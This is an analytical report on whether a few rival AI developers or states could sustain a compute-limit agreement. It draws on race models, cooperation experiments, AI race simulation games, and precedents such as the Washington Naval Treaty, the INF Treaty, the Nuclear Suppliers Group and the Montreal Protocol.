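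| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every row. In the model, it falls only when teams know just their own skill and neglecting safety brings little advantage. Then only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

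When every team's skill is public, the leader takes full precautions if it leads the second team by at least e. With a smaller lead, it sets its safety level s to the lead divided by e. If the top two teams are level, they take no precautions, whether there are two teams in total or five. Extra teams add danger because they make close contests more likely. At μ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

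The model therefore supports part of the claim that a few near-equal rivals are the most driven to race. Near-equality is dangerous, but fewer rivals are usually safer than many. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes towards speed. The paper also separates the incentive to race into impatience, the risk that each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Merging all the developers would end the contest but would not make the merged firm more patient.

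Teams in the 2013 model choose how much care to take only once, with no agreement and no chance to respond to each other. The model therefore shows how dangerous a race could be without cooperation, but not whether the teams could cooperate. The paper suggests that teams might agree to take more care than they would choose alone.

### What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

Knowing more about skill usually makes this race more dangerous, especially when skill matters most. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk with five teams is 0.5% if each team knows only its own skill and 22% if everyone's skill is public. A leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas one that knows only its own skill has to choose its level of safety without knowing whether the contest is close. When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, public knowledge can be safer than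 private knowledge.

This complicates verification. Parties to an agreement want to know what the others are doing, but inspections may also reveal that the race is close.

Fudenberg and Koh found the opposite effect when firms can respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

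The result depends on how the risk compares with the profit growth that firms give up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the outcomes are:

| Annual risk of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
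|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 20%, and safety improves half as fast as the firms can advance. The cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, no promise to advance no faster than safety improves can last, even with only two firms that can each see exactly what the other is doing. These firms consider only their own profits, and if they also cared about harm to the public, they would accept restraint at lower levels of risk.

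In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the agreement. Secrecy weakens this threat. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may notice a breach only after some delay, during which the firm that cheated builds a lead it can keep. If the firms in the example discount the future at 15% a year and the annual risk is 6%, they can sustain pacing only when the delay is about a year or less. At a risk of 10%, the delay can be almost six years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also studied monitoring speed, in a race where a firm that stops cannot start again.

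The two results differ because teams that choose once can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms that choose repeatedly can use it to respond to a breach. The prospect of a response discourages breaches. Public knowledge of capability is therefore most dangerous when there is no agreement or one has just collapsed. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting whether each developer had stayed within its compute limit, without publishing how capable its models were. This would only partly work, because compute is a rough guide to capability.

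### Leaders and followers

A large lead makes the winner more careful in the 2013 model, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower always goes at full speed, while the leader slows down and lets it catch up. The leader will give up its advantage only if it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. In one of their examples, the rival never stops racing. A leader that slows to the speed of safety progress until the rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If safety is far enough behind, the leader never slows down.

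*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that each choose between a moratorium and a race. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Suppose a disaster gives both countries a payoff of zero, and racing alone raises a country's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 73%. Under the paper's formulas, two equal countries would keep to the moratorium unless coming second was at least 47% as bad as a disaster. If one country had a 73% chance of winning under the moratorium, that threshold would rise to 88% for the leader but fall to 32% for the follower.

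Near-equality can therefore help a moratorium even though it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous. A country that is well behind has more to gain by breaking the agreement, because it expects to lose if everyone complies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this concern some experimental support, finding that participants who fell behind made riskier choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends that two-player game to more companies. An agreement could make a trailing country less tempted to break it by giving that country a share of the benefits, such as access to the leader's models, so that it would lose less by coming second.

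In this example, a country evenly matched with its rival would choose the moratorium even if the rival raced, as long as coming second were less than about 21% as bad as a disaster. Between 21% and 47%, each country would stop if it expected the other to stop, and otherwise race. Rivals in that range need reassurance more than punishment, and reassurance is easier to arrange when there are only two of them.

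*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which two equal rivals still race to launch first, even though a catastrophe would harm both. If a country expects its rival to launch an unsafe system anyway, holding back does not protect it. The model includes only the United States and China, though the paper acknowledges that companies and smaller states could also take part.

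### Relative gains and decisive prizes

Two parties may also find it hard to cooperate if each cares mainly about staying ahead of the other. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose a trade deal is worth 10 to one country and 8 to another, and each cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the others. If they are the only two countries, the second is 2 behind and refuses. If there is a third country that gains nothing, the first is 6 ahead of the average and the second is 3 ahead, so both accept.

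A limit on compute may reverse this advantage, because outsiders gain from it without limiting their own compute. Suppose two countries sign an agreement and each gives up 2 units of benefit to reduce a risk, and the reduction is worth 10 units to each of three countries. The signatories gain 8 each, but the outsider gains 10. Each signatory is 1 unit behind the average of the other two countries and would refuse to sign if it cared only about its relative position. A third rival therefore makes relative gains less of an obstacle only if it joins or is too far behind to matter.

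Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the parties do not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. If the United States and China both came to fear a disaster enough to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, their rivalry would be a smaller obstacle to agreement. Otherwise, having only two governments involved would simplify the bargaining but make the rivalry worse.

Players in a repeated game have reason to cooperate only while they expect to meet again. As Oye explains, players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye thought this mattered little in international relations because governments rarely know when they are in the last round. But a developer that expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead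 may think it is in the last round.

The pricing model can include such a prize. If there is a probability ρ in each period that one firm will make an innovation that drives out all the others, the condition for n firms becomes

δ × (1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

At ρ = 20%, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to cooperate. Five need a discount factor of 1, which means valuing future profits as much as present ones, and ten cannot cooperate. This assumes that a firm that cheats is no more likely than the others to make the innovation. A developer that broke a compute limit would be doing so partly to raise its chance of winning, so the real condition is stricter.

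Such a prize may not exist. American developers have usually been only a few months apart, and rivals can copy methods, distil models or steal them. A firm that gets ahead may therefore have to compete again a few months later, so the threat of retaliation would still deter it. But even if there is no prize, cooperation can fail if one important developer believes there is.

In the pricing model, cutting the number of firms from five to two lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.8 to 0.5, but a 37.5% chance per period of a decisive innovation raises it back to 0.8. The number of parties can therefore matter less than how soon they expect someone to win outright. Across these models, the result also depends on how quickly rivals can detect and punish a breach, how evenly matched they are, how much they fear each other's victory, how likely a disaster is, how much speed they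 gain by neglecting safety, and whether outsiders can catch up.

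## Experiments on group size and cooperation

Experimenters can test theories of cooperation by paying people to play simplified versions of the same games. Unlike researchers studying historical cases, they can add players while keeping the other rules fixed. In laboratory markets, cooperation usually breaks down with four or more firms, unless the firms can talk. In experiments on shared benefits, groups of 100 have cooperated at least as well as groups of four.

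### Markets with two to eight firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, set up experimental markets with two, three, four or five firms, each run by a player who repeatedly decided how much to produce. Higher total output lowered the price, so the group earned most when everyone held back, but each firm could earn more by producing extra. Pairs of firms sometimes held back without communicating, whereas groups of four or five rarely did. Developers under a compute limit would face a similar temptation to exceed it.

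Larger groups failed to cooperate even though they have more to gain from it in such markets. If the price falls in a straight line as output rises, and all firms have the same constant cost per unit, two firms each maximizing their own profit still earn 89% of the largest possible joint profit, while four earn only 64%.

Other researchers have mostly found the same pattern. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several replications, including one in which players cooperated more as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. In another, by Waichman and colleagues, pairs cooperated more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant when the players were managers.

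Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, studied what happens when firms can talk to each other. At the University of Exeter, 168 students acted as firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. In each round, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price served all 300 customers, and firms that tied split them. Production cost nothing, so the firms together earned the most if they all charged 100, but any one of them could then take the whole market by charging 99.

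Most groups played 29 rounds without communicating and then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. Their promises were not binding. Sessions lasted about an hour, and students earned an average of £13.71.

| Firms in the market | Average selling price without talking | Average selling price with talking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
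| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when the firms could talk. Eight firms that talked kept prices slightly higher than two firms that did not, so communication made up for a fourfold increase in the number of firms.

The results also differ from the theory of patient firms. After round 20, each further round had a five-in-six chance of happening, which works like a discount factor (δ) of 0.83. The theory's condition for n firms, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, implies that up to six firms should be able to sustain a high price but eight should not. Yet groups of four failed to sustain one when they didn't communicate, and groups of eight partly succeeded when they did. Patience may matter less than whether the players can agree on a plan and reassure each other that they will follow it.

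Larger groups were less likely to restore an agreement after it broke down. In markets where firms could talk, once the price had fallen below 99, the chance that it would return to 100 in the next round was 19% with two firms, 9% with four, 4% with six and 1% with eight. A compute agreement with many parties might therefore need rules agreed in advance for what happens after a breach.

Talking helped groups of four most, raising their average price by about 75 points. Groups of two gained less because they already cooperated fairly well without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms that can already do this have less reason to form a cartel. The five leading AI developers are closer in number to the groups that gained most, although Fonseca and Normann warn against treating four as a special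 number. Competition law now discourages these developers from talking in the way that helped the students.

Talking can also help firms cooperate after the conversation ends. In six more markets with four firms, the students talked first and then played in silence. Their price in the silent rounds declined over time but averaged 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. A control group that never talked stayed near the competitive price throughout, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

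The students saw every firm's price after each round, whereas an AI developer could hide a training run for months. Each firm in the experiment was also a single person with a few pounds at stake, while a chief executive answers to investors, employees and a government. The experiment is therefore good evidence that talking helps when everyone can see who has kept the agreement, but much weaker evidence about organisations that can cheat in secret.

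### Shared benefits in groups of 4 to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found that larger groups did not cooperate less in their experiments. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students from economics classes, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each experiment usually had ten rounds, and each student received 50 tokens per round. Students earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token put into a group account earned every member, including the contributor, a fixed fraction of a cent.

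When that fraction was 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When it was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Most of the students played for up to three extra points on their course average, with several days between decisions. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more.

The results for the largest groups probably understate how willing people were to contribute, because the computer recorded a contribution of zero whenever a student missed a round. In the groups of 100, these automatic zeros made up roughly 35% to 45% of decisions in the second half of the experiment.

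Experimenters get this result by keeping each member's return constant as the group grows. If every member receives 0.3 cents for each one-cent token contributed, the contributor loses 0.7 cents on the token, whatever the group size. But the token produces 1.2 cents in total for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100. If everyone gave everything instead of nothing, each member would gain 10 cents a round in the group of four and $14.50 in the group of 100.

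The size of the smallest coalition that gains, which Schelling asked about, helps explain the pattern. At a return of 0.3, four people who give all their tokens are better off than if nobody had given any. Four people are everyone in a group of four but only 4% of a group of 100, so in the larger group they gain even if the other 96 give nothing. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, it took 34 contributors to break even, and contributions fell steadily over the ten rounds.

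Cooperation therefore depends on each person's return as well as on group size. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had already found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew, but found no effect of group size alone. A firm's return also falls as more firms enter a market, because each new firm reduces the others' share of the profits. A firm that undercuts the rest can also take all their customers, whereas a student who keeps 50 tokens does not take what the others have given.

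A compute agreement combines the two situations, because protection from a disaster resembles the group account and commercial leadership resembles the market. The results for large groups are most encouraging for work such as shared safety research, where each contribution adds to the total. They are less encouraging for a cap on training. One free rider in a group of 100 students reduced the possible benefit by only 1%, whereas a single developer that ignores a cap could cause the disaster that the others limited their training to prevent.

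Even where contributions are added together, people tend to give less as the end of the experiment approaches. In a 60-round experiment with ten people, the share of tokens given fell from 51% to 19%. In two 40-round experiments, it fell from about 58% to 7%. At the same round number, people gave more when they had more rounds left to play, which fits the idea that they were trying to encourage others to contribute later. A developer that expects to win the race soon would have less reason to cooperate now to encourage its rivals to cooperate later.

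Punishment can stop contributions from declining. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, members of four-person groups could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed. Many paid to punish free riders, even ones they would not meet again, and contributions rose. In the models, parties forgive a cheat when punishment would harm them too much, but angry people may punish anyway. It is less clear that a company's board or a finance ministry would do the same.

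### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, added a disaster to a game about shared benefits. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could spend €11 on up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold number of chips, every member lost €15.

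The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged chips of their own, but neither was binding. They then chose once how many chips to buy. When they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none avoided the loss. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, too few even for the lowest possible threshold.

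These groups would have done much better by buying all 200 chips, which would have left each member with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody bought any. (A separate €20 fund kept players from ending up in debt.) But an expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned only about €0.20, made up of a €0.05 payment and €0.15 from lowering the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point. When the threshold was certain, by contrast, the last chip needed saved its buyer the full €15.

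In the underlying model, players who expect the others to do their part will do theirs if

loss from disaster ≥ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct benefit to the buyer) × width of the uncertain range

With these payoffs, cooperation should work if the range is no wider than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using five ranges and ten groups for each.

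| Possible thresholds, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Behaviour changed sharply between the 10-chip and 20-chip ranges, as the model predicted.

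The condition does not include the number of players, so two players with the same costs and losses should fail at the same level of uncertainty as ten. The experiments did not test whether smaller groups would do better, because every group had ten members. When the threshold was known, groups did not seem to need to be small to succeed, but one member could still ruin the result. In both groups that missed the known threshold of 150, a single member had bought far fewer chips than promised.

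People disagree about which level of compute is dangerous. Proposed bans on training runs set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and better training methods keep changing how capable a model of a given size can be. Governments might therefore agree that some level is too dangerous, promise restraint, and still do too little. In the experiment with the widest range of possible thresholds, the average group proposed buying 166 chips, pledged to buy 158 and bought 77.

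A large enough disaster could offset this uncertainty. By the same condition, the students would have had reason to cooperate even with the widest range if each had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Developers who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone should be willing to accept a limit even if they are very unsure where the danger begins. But others doubt that the danger exists, whereas the students all knew the odds and the size of the loss, or at least its range.

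*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises experiments in which groups cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing gradual harm with no threshold. A warning about dangerous AI could therefore lead developers to show some restraint, but not enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators could penalize countries that stay outside an agreement, for example with trade restrictions, rather than rely on fear of the disaster. In a compute agreement, governments could cut off chip supplies to anyone who exceeded an agreed cap. The parties would then know exactly what level of compute triggered the penalty, even if the dangerous level remained uncertain.

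### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games can include spies, elections and governments that take over companies, although organisers have less control over what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams played two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to use its research capacity, and it could keep either choice secret.

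Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI and insurance companies, think tanks, universities and training courses. Another five sessions took place at conferences and had 20 to 60 players each. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Races usually developed between the companies, often with support from their governments. States often tried to negotiate near the end of the game, but usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. When they drafted a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, leading to cyberattacks or military conflict. Teams in most games deceived each other. In one game, the players running Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before safety research was complete, then continued the work in secret.

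These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, with written records for 17 of the games, not from a tally of agreements. The facilitators also helped design the game, decided what happened when teams took unusual actions, and co-wrote the paper, so they could have steered the results without meaning to. The sessions averaged less than five hours, which gave players little time to build trust or negotiate inspections. The frequent failure of last-minute deals is therefore better evidence about rushed negotiations than about negotiations that begin years before a crisis.

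In the games, companies typically sided with their own state, so four teams often became two blocs. In early, unstructured versions, the designers also added teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it directly. They found that these teams had few useful moves and seldom changed the outcome. This gives some support to the idea that an agreement mainly needs the parties near the frontier and their governments. But these trials were informal, and the paper does not compare otherwise identical games with different numbers of leading developers.

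Fernández Domingos and Han had much more control in their 2026 experiment, in which 338 online participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing safe development, or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development, which also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The risk was proportionately lower for a winner who had made fewer unsafe choices.

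With these payoffs, two players who always chose safe development would earn about 59 points each in a race of average length. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 points each at the lowest risk, but only 27 at the middle risk and 7 at the highest. Participants still made many unsafe choices at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and found no significant difference. A person's general willingness to gamble did not predict unsafe choices.

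The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test it before anyone relies on it. It fits the concern that one developer's shortcuts lead others to take their own, and it suggests that this can happen with only two rivals.

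The players had no way to make an agreement, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have kept one. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown in future versions. Their game also imposed the setback only on the winner, or on both players if they tied. A player who expected to lose therefore had little to fear from taking risks, and the rival's unsafe choices mattered to that player only because they made the rival faster.

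## Past agreements among a few powers or producers

Small groups of governments have agreed to limit battleships, ban certain missiles, set conditions on nuclear exports and phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies have formed cartels to restrict output or raise prices. Such agreements have sometimes held for years. Those that lasted tended to share four conditions: the parties could see each other's capacity, unequal parties accepted a formula for their shares, members could restrain newcomers, and joining brought some benefit. Large AI clusters are fairly visible, and control over chip supplies could restrain newcomers. It would be harder to agree on each party's share and to provide a benefit for joining.

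| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | How the parties checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Exchange of data on ships, with no inspectors | 1923 to 1936 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 7 founders, 48 now | Conditions for nuclear exports, but not their quantity | International inspectors in the buying countries | Still exists, but did not meet from 1978 to 1990 |
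| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | 2 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | 1988 to 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 24 countries and the European Economic Community at signing, nearly all states now | Production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | 1989 to the present |

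### Battleships and fixed ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships to keep up with one another. The treaty they signed with France and Italy, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), dealt with their unequal strength by giving each country a fixed share. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, while Japan could have 315,000 tons and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The three largest navies had to scrap ships and abandon building programmes.

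Japan had asked for 70% of American tonnage and settled for 60%. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says the head of the Japanese delegation saw an advantage in the deal because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. Japan also got a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made the larger navies less dangerous near Japan. All five governments could save money, and a U.S. Navy history describes how unpopular military spending had become.

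The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government told the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship was. This was enough to prevent a secret fleet, because a battleship took years to build in a large dockyard. The powers also agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years. The 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended that halt to the end of 1936.

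Competition moved to smaller warships. Ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count as capital ships, so the treaty did not limit their number, and several navies built cruisers right up to those size limits. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to cap cruisers but failed to agree. They succeeded in London in 1930, but many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's lower ratio, and their influence over the government grew. Japan demanded equality, the other two refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, this ended it for all five parties two years later.

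A ratio for the five leading AI developers could start from the compute they used in December 2025. If OpenAI's share is set at 5, Epoch AI's estimates put Google DeepMind at 4.5, Anthropic at 3.4, Meta at 2.9 and SpaceXAI at 1.8. But AI developers rent compute from one another, whereas the naval treaty forbade its members to sell or give warships to other navies. If the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and nothing else changed, Anthropic's compute would rise from about twice SpaceXAI's to almost five times. Each firm would therefore push for the starting date that favored it, and the agreement would need rules for later rentals.

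A ratio based on present compute would be much harder for China to accept than the 5 to 3 ratio that Japan came to resent, since Parrack estimates the American lead at about 9 to 1. An equal ceiling would be hard for the United States to accept. If it were set at 1 million H100e, roughly what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers alone would have to give up more than 90% of their chips. Negotiators could avoid both problems by setting the same maximum size for each country's training runs and leaving total compute unequal. China might accept this more readily than a 9 to 1 ratio, though the United States would keep its advantage in running experiments and serving customers.

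Any ratio would need frequent revision. The naval powers planned to meet after eight years to consider new technology. If the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 6,600-fold over eight years.

### Missiles and the limits of inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had only two parties, yet it took seven years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks in 1980 on land-based missiles that threatened Europe and the western Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Soviet negotiators wanted British and French weapons to count towards the Western total, while the Americans insisted on a strictly bilateral agreement. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, as new American missiles were arriving in Europe, and formal talks did not resume until March 1985. Negotiators of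 a compute limit could similarly disagree about how to count chips in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company owns and OpenAI uses.

The two governments finally agreed on a limit of zero for both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In return for destroying more, the Soviet Union secured the removal of American missiles that could reach its territory. NATO governments had agreed to install new missiles while offering to negotiate, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to give up its missiles only if it faced a similar threat. A government that expects talks on compute might likewise build clusters first to have something to trade.

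Both countries accepted more intrusive inspections than in any earlier treaty between them. They exchanged data on every missile the treaty covered and opened listed sites to visits at short notice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors from each country lived outside a former missile plant in the other and checked vehicles leaving it. NATO says the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the June 1991 deadline.

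The inspections ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s. Inspectors might have missed it even if they had stayed, because they could visit only the sites listed in the treaty. The Americans said that Russia had disguised the programme by splitting the tests. It used a fixed launcher to test the missile at ranges well beyond 500 km, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and a mobile launcher to test it at ranges below 500 km. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

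By 2008 American officials had noticed activity that worried them. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, publicly accused it of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation and said the missile's range was under 480 km. It offered to display the missile, but the Americans replied that looking at it would not establish its range. Russia's deputy foreign minister attributed the treaty's end to the American withdrawal (Ryabkov, 2019, *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at the briefing*).

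Large AI data centres, like battleships, are visible during construction, and satellites can find them. But seeing the chips does not reveal whether they are training a forbidden model, so monitoring would have to be continuous for as long as the limit lasted. It would also have to work much faster than it did for these missiles, since American developers may lead Chinese ones by only three to nine months.

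The treaty also failed to restrain China, which had never been a party and could keep building the missiles that the United States and Russia had agreed to give up. President Trump cited China's growing missile force, as well as the Russian violation, when he announced the withdrawal. Under a compute agreement, the firms that supply chips and chipmaking machines could slow such an outsider, an option the missile treaty lacked.

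### Nuclear exporters and the power of one refusal

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive that it had made with technology from Canada and the United States. The American government responded by inviting six other exporters to confidential talks: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that American officials kept the group small to improve its chances of success. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, reported general agreement at the April 1975 meeting that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives from what they bought.

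The seven soon agreed on a list of equipment that would require international inspection whenever they sold it to a state without nuclear weapons. They could not agree on whether a buyer should have to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it had built itself. In 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven favoured this rule and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused, objecting to tying exports to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not signed. West Germany had reservations about a proposed moratorium on selling the most sensitive technology. *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (Vest, 1976) connected these reservations partly to a deal with Brazil.

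After September 1977 the full group did not meet for more than 13 years. France opposed further meetings, partly because it feared that developing countries would see the suppliers as ganging up on them, and the American government had turned to other talks. Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying equipment that the guidelines did not cover, such as inverters. These electrical devices have ordinary industrial uses, but some can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain learned of Pakistan's interest in 1976 and had to ask other supplier governments one by one to stop the sales. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

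The group closed these gaps only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and a change in French policy. Members began to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities and to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The group's own account, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), says it now has 48 members, decides by consensus and cannot legally bind them. New members must be able to supply the listed goods and have export laws that enforce the guidelines. In 2008 the group allowed sales to India's civilian reactors as an exception, even though India had not accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

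The group's survival is weaker evidence than it may seem that a compute agreement could work, because its members were restricting other countries. Under a compute agreement, the leaders in AI would have to restrict themselves. The 1970s guidelines covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons, and Britain made sure that they would not affect its own status as a nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate during the Cold War because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

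The precedent fits better if a few supplier states are trying to keep AI chips away from others. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would form a smaller group than the original seven, but any of them could still protect its own sales by blocking consensus. AI chips would also pose the same difficulty as inverters, because most buyers have legitimate uses for them. As China's chip industry grows, the suppliers would have to bring in China, which their controls now target, or accept that it could supply buyers outside the agreement.

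### Ozone, substitutes and the reward for joining

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The 1987 agreement required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase them out completely by 1996.

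Governments could ask for this because substitutes were being developed. CFC producers expected to make and sell many of them, so a worldwide limit threatened their old products without destroying their business. A limit also protected companies that invested in substitutes against being undercut by competitors that kept selling cheap CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them and, later, products containing CFCs. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption, had ratified it, so early members knew they would not be cutting back alone.

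Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can check the reported totals by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, which the protocol had already banned, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A limit on AI training could not be checked this way, because training runs leave no comparable trace.

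AI compute also has no obvious substitute like the gases that replaced CFCs, which did nearly the same job with much less harm to the ozone layer. A safer but less capable model cannot give a developer the same commercial advantage as the most capable one. More efficient training methods replace compute, but they would undermine a cap. The closest equivalent may be selling access to existing models, which would let companies earn money during a pause in training.

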